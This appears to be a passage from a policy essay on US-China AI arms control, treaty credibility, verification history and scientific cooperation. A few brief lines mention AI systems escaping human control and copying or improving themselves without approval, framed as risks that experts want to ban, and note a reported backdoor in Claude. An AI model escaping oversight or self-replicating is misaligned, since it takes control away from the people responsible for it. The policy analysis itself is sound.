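| 5 | 6 | Pays and keeps it | Makes no promise | Yes, if A pays |

The sacrifice has to be between 5 and 8 points. If it were smaller, the unreliable state would make it and cheat anyway, and if it were larger, even the reliable state would refuse. Penalties can also be too large. Martin suggests that governments avoid very severe ones because circumstances change, and a state that could not leave a bad agreement might never join. This is one reason arms treaties usually contain an exit clause.

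### Whether voters hold leaders to their word

A democracy might seem to have a built-in penalty for breaking its promises. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) modelled crises in which leaders who back down after a public confrontation suffer *audience costs* at home. He argued that because democratic leaders face a stronger domestic audience, their signals should be more credible than those of authoritarian leaders. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders can signal their intentions. They can tie their hands, by creating a penalty they will suffer later if they don't follow through, or sink costs up front, for instance by mobilising troops. In his model, leaders did better on average by tying their hands, although this also made war more likely.

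If audience-cost theory applied to AI, an American president who announced a training limit on television would find it hard to abandon, and China could rely on that. But Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, examined crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any sign of audience costs. Leaders usually kept their threats vague enough to back out of. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched what the leader had said, and authoritarian opponents did not perceive the domestic pressure that the theory says holds leaders to their threats.

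These studies are about threats to use force, and a promise of restraint may work differently. But Snyder and Borghard's point about voters applies fairly easily here too. Americans who feared losing a race to China would probably forgive a president who resumed training, while those who feared AI would be angry even without a treaty. So a Chinese official would learn more from opinion polls about AI than from the president's promise.

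Research on military alliances comes closest to directly testing whether democracies keep their promises, and its findings are divided. Gaubatz (1996), in *Democratic states and commitment in international relations*, found that alliances between democracies lasted longer than other alliances. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, objected that a long alliance is not necessarily a reliable one. They looked at whether allies intervened when called on and concluded that democracies were less reliable, partly because governments change and new ones answer to different interests. Democracies also tend to write looser alliance treaties, which may require only consultation and are therefore easier to keep.

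Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, argue that domestic institutions matter less than the geopolitical situation and a state's opportunities to break its promises. If they are right, a rival should care less about whether a government is democratic than about how easily it could resume its program. By one count that Martin cites, allies break their commitments in war about a quarter of the time, and rivals may be less reliable because they don't start out on the same side.

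### Stopping by order and resuming by order

Private ownership would slow a government down in joining an agreement but probably not in leaving it. A company that loses money under a pause has good reason to fight it in court, which delays compliance. The same company has no reason to fight an order lifting the pause and would probably welcome one, and some companies would lobby for it.

A promise written into law takes longer to reverse. If Congress passed a licensing statute like the one Belfield's scheme would need, a new president could not repeal it alone but could decline to enforce it. In 2024 Congress required the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok to sell its American business or face a ban. In January 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law. Apple and Google, afraid of breaking it, still kept TikTok out of their app stores for almost four weeks,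 until the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not face penalties.

Congress could also pass a statute limiting a state project, or refuse to pay for forbidden training runs, as it did with the disputed missile defence tests in 1987. But the staff who would have to refuse an illegal order would work for the president who gave it, and they would not face the risk of fines that worried Apple and Google.

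How much this matters depends on what the state has promised.

| Promise | What the rival needs most | Advantage of a state project | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause | Everyone stops at the same time | One order stops all frontier training | Staff and chips stay ready for an early, secret restart |
| Permanent limit | The promise survives changes of government | The state can dismantle its own equipment without compensating anyone | Each new leader can restart by order |
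| Data sharing | Data keep coming when relations are bad | One set of records to hand over | One order cuts everything off |

For a short pause, a state's ability to keep its promise matters most, because the leader who made the promise will usually still be in office when the pause ends. A state project is a good partner for such a pause if monitors are already on site.

A permanent limit has to outlast the people who negotiated it. Suppose, for illustration, that each new administration has a 20% chance of wanting to leave. A promise that any president can cancel would then have about a 33% chance of surviving five administrations (0.8^5). If a statute blocked half of the attempts to leave, the chance would rise to about 59% (0.9^5). Even a modest obstacle can make a promise much more likely to last over a long period, so a rival should care more about the statute than about who owns the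 data centres.

Ownership probably matters least for data sharing, because even private developers' reports would have to go through Washington to reach Beijing, and officials could stop forwarding them overnight. The exception is information that companies publish for their own reasons, such as the reports on the Hugging Face break-in.

### Four treaties that ended

Past agreements on states' own weapons offer discouraging evidence of states' willingness to keep them in force. The United States withdrew from three in less than 20 years, and a fourth has now expired.

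| Treaty | What it limited | How it ended | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Defences against long-range missiles | US notice in December 2001, effective June 2002 | Work on interceptor silos in Alaska began within days |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | US notice in February 2019, effective August 2019 | The US tested a previously banned missile 16 days later |
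| Open Skies Treaty (1992) | Nothing, but members could fly unarmed observation planes over each other | US notice in May 2020, effective November 2020 | Russia left in December 2021 |
| New START (2010) | Deployed long-range nuclear weapons | Russia suspended it in February 2023, and it expired in February 2026 | No replacement |

Reagan's lawyers had spent years trying to reinterpret the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but President George W. Bush withdrew from it. The treaty let either side leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Congress did not vote on the withdrawal, and a federal court dismissed a suit against it by thirty-two members of the House.

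Congress tried harder with Open Skies, passing a law that required 120 days' warning before the president gave formal notice of withdrawal. The Trump administration gave notice without waiting, arguing that the law was unconstitutional. Joe Biden criticised the withdrawal as a candidate, but decided as president not to rejoin. A legislature has much less power to keep a president in a treaty than to block money for a weapon.

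A state can have a good reason to withdraw from a treaty, such as a rival breaking it first. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty after accusing Russia for years of having a banned missile, which Russia denied.

All three withdrawals came with about six months' public warning. That might be enough for missiles, but a departing state could do far too much AI training in that time if it stopped obeying the limits straight away. A project with a million chips could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about three days, or about 60 such runs in six months. In 2019 the United States suspended its obligations under the missile treaty the same day it gave notice, though it waited for the treaty to end before testing a missile the treaty had banned. An AI treaty would need to keep the limits and the inspectors in place during the notice period, and a rival would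 still need its own plans in case the departing state ignored that rule.

### After New START

New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. When Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, he said he could not let Americans inspect Russian nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Russia stopped the required data exchanges. It still promised to respect the caps, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Both governments said they were keeping to the limits, Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports, but for three years neither could send inspectors to check.

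Monitoring therefore failed well before the limit did. That is a problem for a rival, which most needs inspectors when relations are bad. In an AI agreement, a state could expel inspectors over an unrelated war and say, perhaps truthfully, that it was still obeying the cap on training.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed a single extension of up to five years, which the two governments had used in 2021. Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump did not take up the offer. His administration argued that a treaty with Russia alone made no sense while China's arsenal was growing, and China refused to join. Putin's offer would have been another promise that either side could reverse without penalty. It might still have been worth having, because both sides had satellites and spies to watch each other's launchers.

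The day after the treaty ended, the Kremlin said that Russian and American negotiators had agreed to start new talks quickly (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Six months later, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said the talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

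In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply. In the two-period example, the declaration belongs in the top row of the table.

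Ownership explains little about why these treaties lasted or failed, because states owned the weapons both while the treaties worked and while they fell apart. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers private industry and still has the United States, Russia and China as members, but it is an easier case because hardly anyone in those countries wants to make chemical weapons openly.

### Reductions that outlasted the promise

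The same treaties also produced disarmament. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991 while inspectors from the other side watched. Russia and the United States met New START's limits by the February 2018 deadline. Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2017 and the United States in 2023, and international inspectors verified both.

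The two countries now have roughly 4,000 nuclear warheads each, according to expert estimates cited by Fox News, down from more than 60,000 combined in the mid-1980s. Foreign inspectors did not watch most of the dismantling, so the reduction is weaker evidence for verification than the destroyed missiles are.

The end of the missile treaty in 2019 did not restore the missiles destroyed under it. The United States tested a new one within weeks, but the Army did not send a launcher for missiles of that range overseas until April 2024, when one went to the Philippines. Destroying the weapons gave each side years of protection if the other changed its mind, which the legal promise alone could not have done.

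A paused national AGI project would offer much less protection. Its chips and staff would still be in place, and managers could restart a training run in an afternoon. To imitate the missile treaty, a government would have to break the project up by sending its researchers elsewhere and destroying its chips or putting them under foreign monitoring. Destroying a million chips at about $30,000 each would cost $30 billion, a sunk cost in Fearon's sense that an insincere government would find hard to justify. A state could order its own chips destroyed, while private owners would demand compensation. This is probably the best argument for state ownership as a route to a permanent limit, but a leader who had just spent years building the project would have to be willing to dismantle it.

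Even then, researchers would remember what had worked, and a hidden copy of a model might survive. Replacement chips would also be better than the ones destroyed.

### The side nobody was inspecting

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 failed in a way that inspections could not prevent. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and accept extensive monitoring, and the United States and others agreed to lift sanctions. Iran acted first, shipping out more than 11 tonnes of enriched uranium, putting thousands of centrifuges into storage and filling the core of its Arak reactor with concrete before the main sanctions ended in January 2016.

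President Barack Obama never submitted the Iran nuclear deal to the Senate as a treaty. During the talks, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Trump did so in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its main commitments. He did it even though Boeing had agreed to sell Iran's national airline 80 planes, worth almost $17 billion at list prices. The US Treasury revoked the licence for the sale.

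Under the Iran nuclear deal, all the inspectors were in Iran. Inspecting the United States would not have helped, because Trump announced the US withdrawal on television. Iran had plenty of warning but no way to stop him, so the deal's weakness in this case was entirely that the United States was unwilling to keep its promise.

Iran kept within the limits for about a year, then began to exceed them in 2019. The state owned the program, so Iran's leaders could order more enrichment, using the centrifuges and expertise that the deal had left intact. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% needed for a bomb, according to an agency estimate in Okaz's *«الوكالة الذرية» : 440 كيلوغراماً من اليورانيوم الإيراني في المجهول*. Iran has kept inspectors out of its main nuclear sites since July 2025, the month after the Israeli and American bombing.

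A second war began in February 2026, and the next attempt at a promise was vaguer. In June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum of broad principles for ending the war, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Within about a week they disagreed over what it meant. The head of the IAEA said his inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, while Iran said they could come only after a final deal, according to Scripps News' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). By November the inspectors had seen the Bushehr power plant but none of the bombed enrichment sites. Iran's deputy foreign minister suggested that the agency wanted to see the damage to assess how well American weapons had worked, according to The New Arab's *Third US aircraft carrier arrives, Iran says tankers hit mines*.

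An AI agreement between the United States and China would be more balanced, since both would presumably limit training and admit inspectors. But Washington might also ease its controls on chip exports in exchange for Chinese restraint, which would resemble sanctions relief. Officials could reverse that concession by order, whoever owned the American labs, and Trump changed his tone on AI cooperation twice in about eight weeks in the autumn of 2026. A Chinese negotiator who remembered Iran's experience would want the chips to arrive in stages, with each stage delivered before China dismantled anything more.

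## What cooperation between US and Soviet weapons laboratories shows

While the US and Soviet governments were making and abandoning promises about nuclear weapons, some of their weapons scientists were visiting each other's laboratories. By the 1990s, Americans from Los Alamos were working in Russian cities that the Soviet Union had left off its maps. This history is probably the best evidence that two state AI projects could work together, since both weapons programs were state-run and did the same job. But a private environmental group set up the first American monitoring station at a Soviet test site, when the two governments could not agree on how to measure an explosion.

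### The argument over Soviet tests

In 1974 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not approve it until 1990, but both governments said they were observing the limit from 1976.

Seismometers around the world can detect a blast that big. Estimating its yield is harder. As van der Vink and Paine explain in *The Politics of Verification* (1993), analysts measured the explosion's seismic magnitude and converted it into a yield with a formula of this form:

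magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the site

A and B came from earlier tests of known yield, many of them in Nevada. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves, so an explosion of the same size in Soviet Kazakhstan looks bigger. American scientists had seen a similar error in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

In 1977 the Air Force's scientific reviewers accepted that a correction was needed, but they recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, so as not to underestimate Soviet tests. This left a large error because magnitude is a logarithmic scale. At a site that exaggerated yields as much as the Alaskan one, a legal test of 150 kilotons would still have looked like about 290 kilotons. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

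Van der Vink and Paine blame a conflict of interest, since the agencies that judged whether a test ban was verifiable also opposed further limits on testing. Paine was not neutral, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the environmental group that later set up the monitoring station. But the two also cite a 1988 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which found that the measurements of Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

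### Three stations in Kazakhstan

On 28 May 1986, NRDC agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around the main nuclear test site in each country. The Soviet Union was then nine months into a moratorium on its own tests and wanted the United States to join. In July, American seismologists installed the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986).

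The project's aim was mostly political. A Soviet scientist told reporters that it was meant to convince sceptics that devices inside the Soviet Union could verify a test ban. Thomas Cochran, the NRDC scientist who conceived the project, told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that the stations already operating outside the country could detect small explosions.

American officials were less accommodating than Soviet ones. According to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the Reagan administration would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites near the Nevada test range only if they also watched an American test and a demonstration of the administration's preferred measuring device. The seismologists were therefore going to help choose the sites without visiting them.

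NRDC expected to spend $2.4 million in the first year and was willing to hand the project over to the American government. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey continue the work with 12 stations. The White House refused, while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory.

The project had more success in Congress. On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to withhold funding for one year from all but the smallest nuclear tests. NRDC, which had an interest in claiming credit, thought its project had helped persuade moderates such as Les Aspin that Soviet attitudes to verification were changing. House and Senate negotiators dropped the measure just before the October summit in Iceland.

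In September 1987, American and Soviet scientists set off three large chemical explosions to test the stations' sensitivity. The following April, a consortium of American universities called IRIS, together with the Geological Survey, began a joint program with the Soviet Academy that planned about 20 stations. In a Russian history of the NRDC project, Amramina and Pilipenko argue that the project showed scientists and private groups could achieve what politicians could not.

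### Measuring each other's bombs

The administration preferred a device called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole drilled about ten metres from the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments record how quickly it shortens. Analysts then calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock.

For large tests, the administration claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, so a 150-kiloton explosion could measure from about 115 to 195 kilotons. It credited seismic methods with only a factor of two, or 75 to 300 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine consider this comparison unfair. Combining three independent seismic measurements would bring the factor to about 1.5, and calibrating the Soviet test site with explosions of known yield would have reduced it further.

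The United States insisted on CORRTEX, while the Soviet Union wanted seismic measurements. In December 1987 they agreed to allow either method, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. Each side could measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons on the other's test range. This Joint Verification Experiment was meant to make it easier to agree on how to verify the threshold treaty, according to a White House statement at the Reagan Library (1988).

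The experiment took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and near Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The Soviet team in Nevada included specialists from both the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

The Nevada results were slightly awkward for the Americans. CORRTEX measured the explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, while the Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant seismic stations had measured it at 140. The State Department said the test complied with the treaty, and it was probably right, because the CORRTEX reading exceeded the limit by much less than the device's margin of error. But American officials had spent years treating similar uncertainty about Soviet tests as a sign of cheating.

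On the day of the second test, the White House said the two experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective (Reagan Library). In June 1990, the two governments signed a new verification protocol that provided for on-site measurement and for seismic stations in the host country. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October, and the treaty took effect on 11 December, so American inspectors never measured a Soviet test under the rules their government had demanded for most of a decade.

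The experiment also did little to advance a complete test ban. CORRTEX needs a hole beside the bomb, so it cannot detect a secret test. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left the Reagan Defense Department, wrote in 1988 that officials who opposed a complete ban saw this limitation as an advantage, because discussions about CORRTEX took up time. Van der Vink and Paine speculate that Soviet weapons scientists welcomed the device for the same reason.

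Testing ended mainly because of pressure from outside the laboratories. After two Soviet tests leaked radioactive material in February 1989, protests in Kazakhstan grew into a movement to close the test site there, which shut in 1991. The US Congress imposed a moratorium on American tests in 1992. This is a reason to be cautious about any verification method that two AI developers design together. Their engineers may be good at checking each other's work, but they also have an interest in limits that let both sides keep building.

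### After the Soviet collapse

PONARS Eurasia's *Doomed to Cooperate* traces the idea of regular cooperation between the laboratories to the 1988 experiment, which introduced the scientists to each other. It shares its title with a two-volume history edited by Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997.

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, and less than two months later Washington and Moscow approved an exchange of visits by laboratory directors. The directors of the Russian laboratories at Sarov and Snezhinsk visited Livermore and Los Alamos, and Hecker and his Livermore counterpart, John Nuckolls, visited the two formerly secret Russian cities, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Nuclear cooperation essential*.

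By then American officials feared Russian weakness more than a Russian attack. *Doomed to Cooperate* (Hecker, 2017) describes worldwide concern that the former Soviet states would lose control of tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, more than a million kilograms of weapons material and hundreds of thousands of nuclear workers. Russian scientists shared this concern at a Moscow meeting in 1992, according to CISAC's *Cooperation of U.S., Russian Scientists Helped Avoid Nuclear Catastrophe*. Vladimir Nechai, the director of the laboratory at Snezhinsk, killed himself in 1996 when it could not pay its staff.

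The scientists began with joint physics experiments, which built trust and gave Russian researchers some income. From 1994, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia helped Russian institutes protect their plutonium and enriched uranium with fences, cameras, radiation detectors at the gates and computerised accounting. The Soviet system had relied mainly on guards and closed cities, and theft by unpaid employees had not been a major concern.

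The cooperation had limits even in these good years. The United States was offering free equipment to protect Russia's own nuclear material. But in 2001 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that Russia was still keeping American teams out of roughly 100 of the 250 or so buildings that needed better security. Many of those 100 were at weapons sites, where Russian officials worried about national security secrets.

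Relations worsened after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. At the end of that year Russia told the United States that it would stop most of the joint security work, and in 2016 it suspended an agreement on nuclear research. The laboratories had worked together for more than 20 years, but they could not continue without their governments' permission.

### Why the scientists could work together

The laboratories' similarity made cooperation easier. Each country had two that designed warheads, so a physicist from Sarov could easily find a colleague at Los Alamos who had worked on the same problems. The directors could also assign staff and make decisions on the spot. The Arms Control Association's *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* adds that some policymakers put their jobs at risk to support the work.

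Contractors ran the American laboratories. The University of California managed Los Alamos and Livermore, and AT&T and then Martin Marietta managed Sandia. Hecker's authority came from managing a laboratory on the government's behalf, with its permission and money. A private AI developer under a similar contract could probably cooperate with foreign counterparts in much the same way, so this history does not show that the state has to own the developer.

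The subjects were also well suited to cooperation. A Russian institute could accept help with fences and cameras without revealing how its warheads worked, and both countries were safer if nobody could steal plutonium. After the Trilateral Initiative, the scientists built a plutonium detector that likewise gave answers without revealing secrets.

Politics mattered more than any of these factors. During talks on a complete test ban in 1979, the United States proposed an American seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow, and the Soviet Union accepted a few months later. Then Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, and Washington decided it could not send the equipment, even though American seismologists were able to run the station and their Soviet colleagues were willing to host it. Obninsk became the data centre for the joint program that began in 1988.

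Still, the scientists did more than follow their governments. NRDC's stations went up in the summer of 1986, before the Iceland summit and more than a year before the governments agreed on their own experiment. After that, the Reagan administration could no longer easily deny that the Soviet Union would let American instruments near its main test site. Whether the stations sped up the official agreement is less clear, since Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations anyway.

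### Who would play the laboratories' part in AI

The table compares the conditions that helped the weapons laboratories with what private developers and state projects could offer.

| What helped the laboratories | Private AI developers | State AGI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Counterparts doing the same work | Yes, at several firms in each country | Yes, if both countries have one |
| Directors who could commit their staff | Yes, but each only for one firm | Yes, for all of the country's frontier work |
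| Government permission | Not needed for published research, but probably needed for sensitive work | Needed for almost everything |
| Money | Plenty | Plenty, if leaders support the work |
| A danger that both feared more than each other | Partly, since both worry about theft, criminals and AI that escapes control | Partly, but officials may fear losing the race more |
| Subjects that gave away no designs | Each firm could decide what to discuss | Officials would have to clear each subject |

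State projects have an advantage when the two sides want to work together on something large and sensitive, such as building a device to check each other's data centres. One director on each side could assign a team, and the government would already be paying. The American and Soviet governments agreed in principle on their joint experiment in September 1987 and carried out the first explosion about eleven months later. It would probably have taken them longer if several companies had owned the test sites.

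Private firms have an advantage because they can start cooperating without permission. Their researchers publish, attend the same conferences and move between employers. Many Chinese developers release their models openly, so American researchers can test them without an invitation. But an American company that gave technical advice to a Chinese rival would have to consider export controls, competition law and Congress. It also could not promise anything about how its domestic competitors would behave.

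Government testing bodies could take part under either arrangement. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has tested companies' models by agreement. Its Chinese counterpart is probably the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and institutes. Neither trains frontier models, so their staff would know less than the developers about how the models work. The 1988 seismic program worked without weapons designers, using a similar mix of universities and a government agency on the American side.

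An outside group would find it harder to do for AI what NRDC did for nuclear testing. An underground explosion sends waves through the whole planet, so a seismologist can estimate its size without the tester's cooperation. A training run gives off only rough signs, such as power use. Independent scientists could help design checks, but they couldn't measure much unless the developers gave them access.

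### The conversations already happening

Chinese and Western experts already meet regularly in unofficial talks called Track II dialogues, where participants can speak for themselves without committing their governments. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* cites Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, which counted 12 such dialogues between China and the West. According to Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), Chinese and American experts have discussed AI systems that escape human control, AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks.

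Leading scientists attend some of these meetings. At one in Beijing in March 2024, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and others signed a statement on red lines that called for a ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. The signatories did not represent their governments or any large developer, so the statement did not require anyone to change a training run.

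The longest-running dialogue on AI and national security is probably the one that Tsinghua CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have convened since 2019. Participants found that they needed to agree on what each side meant by its terms, so Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) gives parallel American and Chinese definitions. The teams added nine terms in March 2025 and another in January 2026. This is slow work, but a treaty limit on "training" or "autonomous" systems would need much the same definitions. R. David Edelman, who has taken part for seven years, said in Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US-China dialogue* (2026) that mutual anxiety about AI and national security seems to unite the two countries.

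In September 2026 two participants published recommendations for their governments. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents these as an American and a Chinese perspective. As The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports them, they overlap a good deal:

- **Melanie Sisson of Brookings** argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure.
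- **Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University** wants explicit bans on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems on its own, and protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same words for different levels of autonomy.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. They include no inspections or limits on training, according to the same report, so they are closer to a code of conduct than to the Joint Verification Experiment. That may be a sensible start, because each government controls its own armed forces, whoever builds the models.

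Calls on the hotline could also go unanswered. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, points out that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls on the existing crisis line after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She says Chinese officials will not talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. Merging China's developers into one state project would not shorten that chain of command, and might also prevent the people who understood an incident from talking until the leadership had decided.

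China's Foreign Ministry assigns AI to the department that already handles arms control, while the United States divides the subject among the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. A single national project might give the Chinese department a clearer technical counterpart, but so might a single American office for AI arms control.

### Whether cooperation would give away secrets

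American and Chinese weapons laboratories have already tried to cooperate. In the mid-1990s, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia began a smaller version of the Russian program with Chinese nuclear scientists, and in 1998 the two sides demonstrated methods for protecting nuclear material at an institute near Beijing. The following year, a congressional committee led by Representative Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs, which China denied. The program ended, although investigators thought that the best-known theft, of the W-88 warhead's design, had happened before the exchanges began.

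In 2016 the United States and China opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. NTI (2026) reports that strategic competition has since derailed official work on the subject, although experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

AI safety research is also harder to separate from secrets than the work of securing plutonium. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually makes it more useful too. A test of whether a model can break into computer networks has to draw out its full ability, and the details would interest anyone who wanted to use the model as a weapon. Protecting models from theft looks like the closest match for the work in Russia, because the American and Chinese governments both want to keep dangerous models away from criminals. But better security at Chinese laboratories would also keep out American spies, whom Washington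 might need to check that China was keeping an agreement.

Proposals for cooperation therefore differ on what to share. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, wants Trump and Xi to declare that research on aligning and controlling AI is a public good and that both countries should publish it. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose a modest exchange of technical practices on cyber threats, weapons misuse and unreliable systems, and would not negotiate over access to American models. They also want each delegation to include technical experts alongside senior officials.

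Former American officials quoted by Chow argue that talks would help Washington learn about China's AI advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a fair reply to people who think only China would gain, but it would hardly reassure Chinese officials. Tsinghua CISS describes suspicion spreading on both sides. American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models, and Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's Claude after a Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor.

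A state project would probably make scientists more cautious about talking to foreign colleagues. By 1988 the American nuclear laboratories had spent four decades working out which facts were secret, so officials could tell a physicist roughly what he could say to a Soviet visitor. A new AGI project would have no such rules, and the safest choice for its security officers would be to refuse every request. Researchers at private laboratories might have to stop conversations they now have freely, because a government that took over their laboratory could classify work they had been publishing. If Washington builds a national project, it could decide beforehand which safety research stays open and give a small team standing permission to discuss it with Chinese colleagues.
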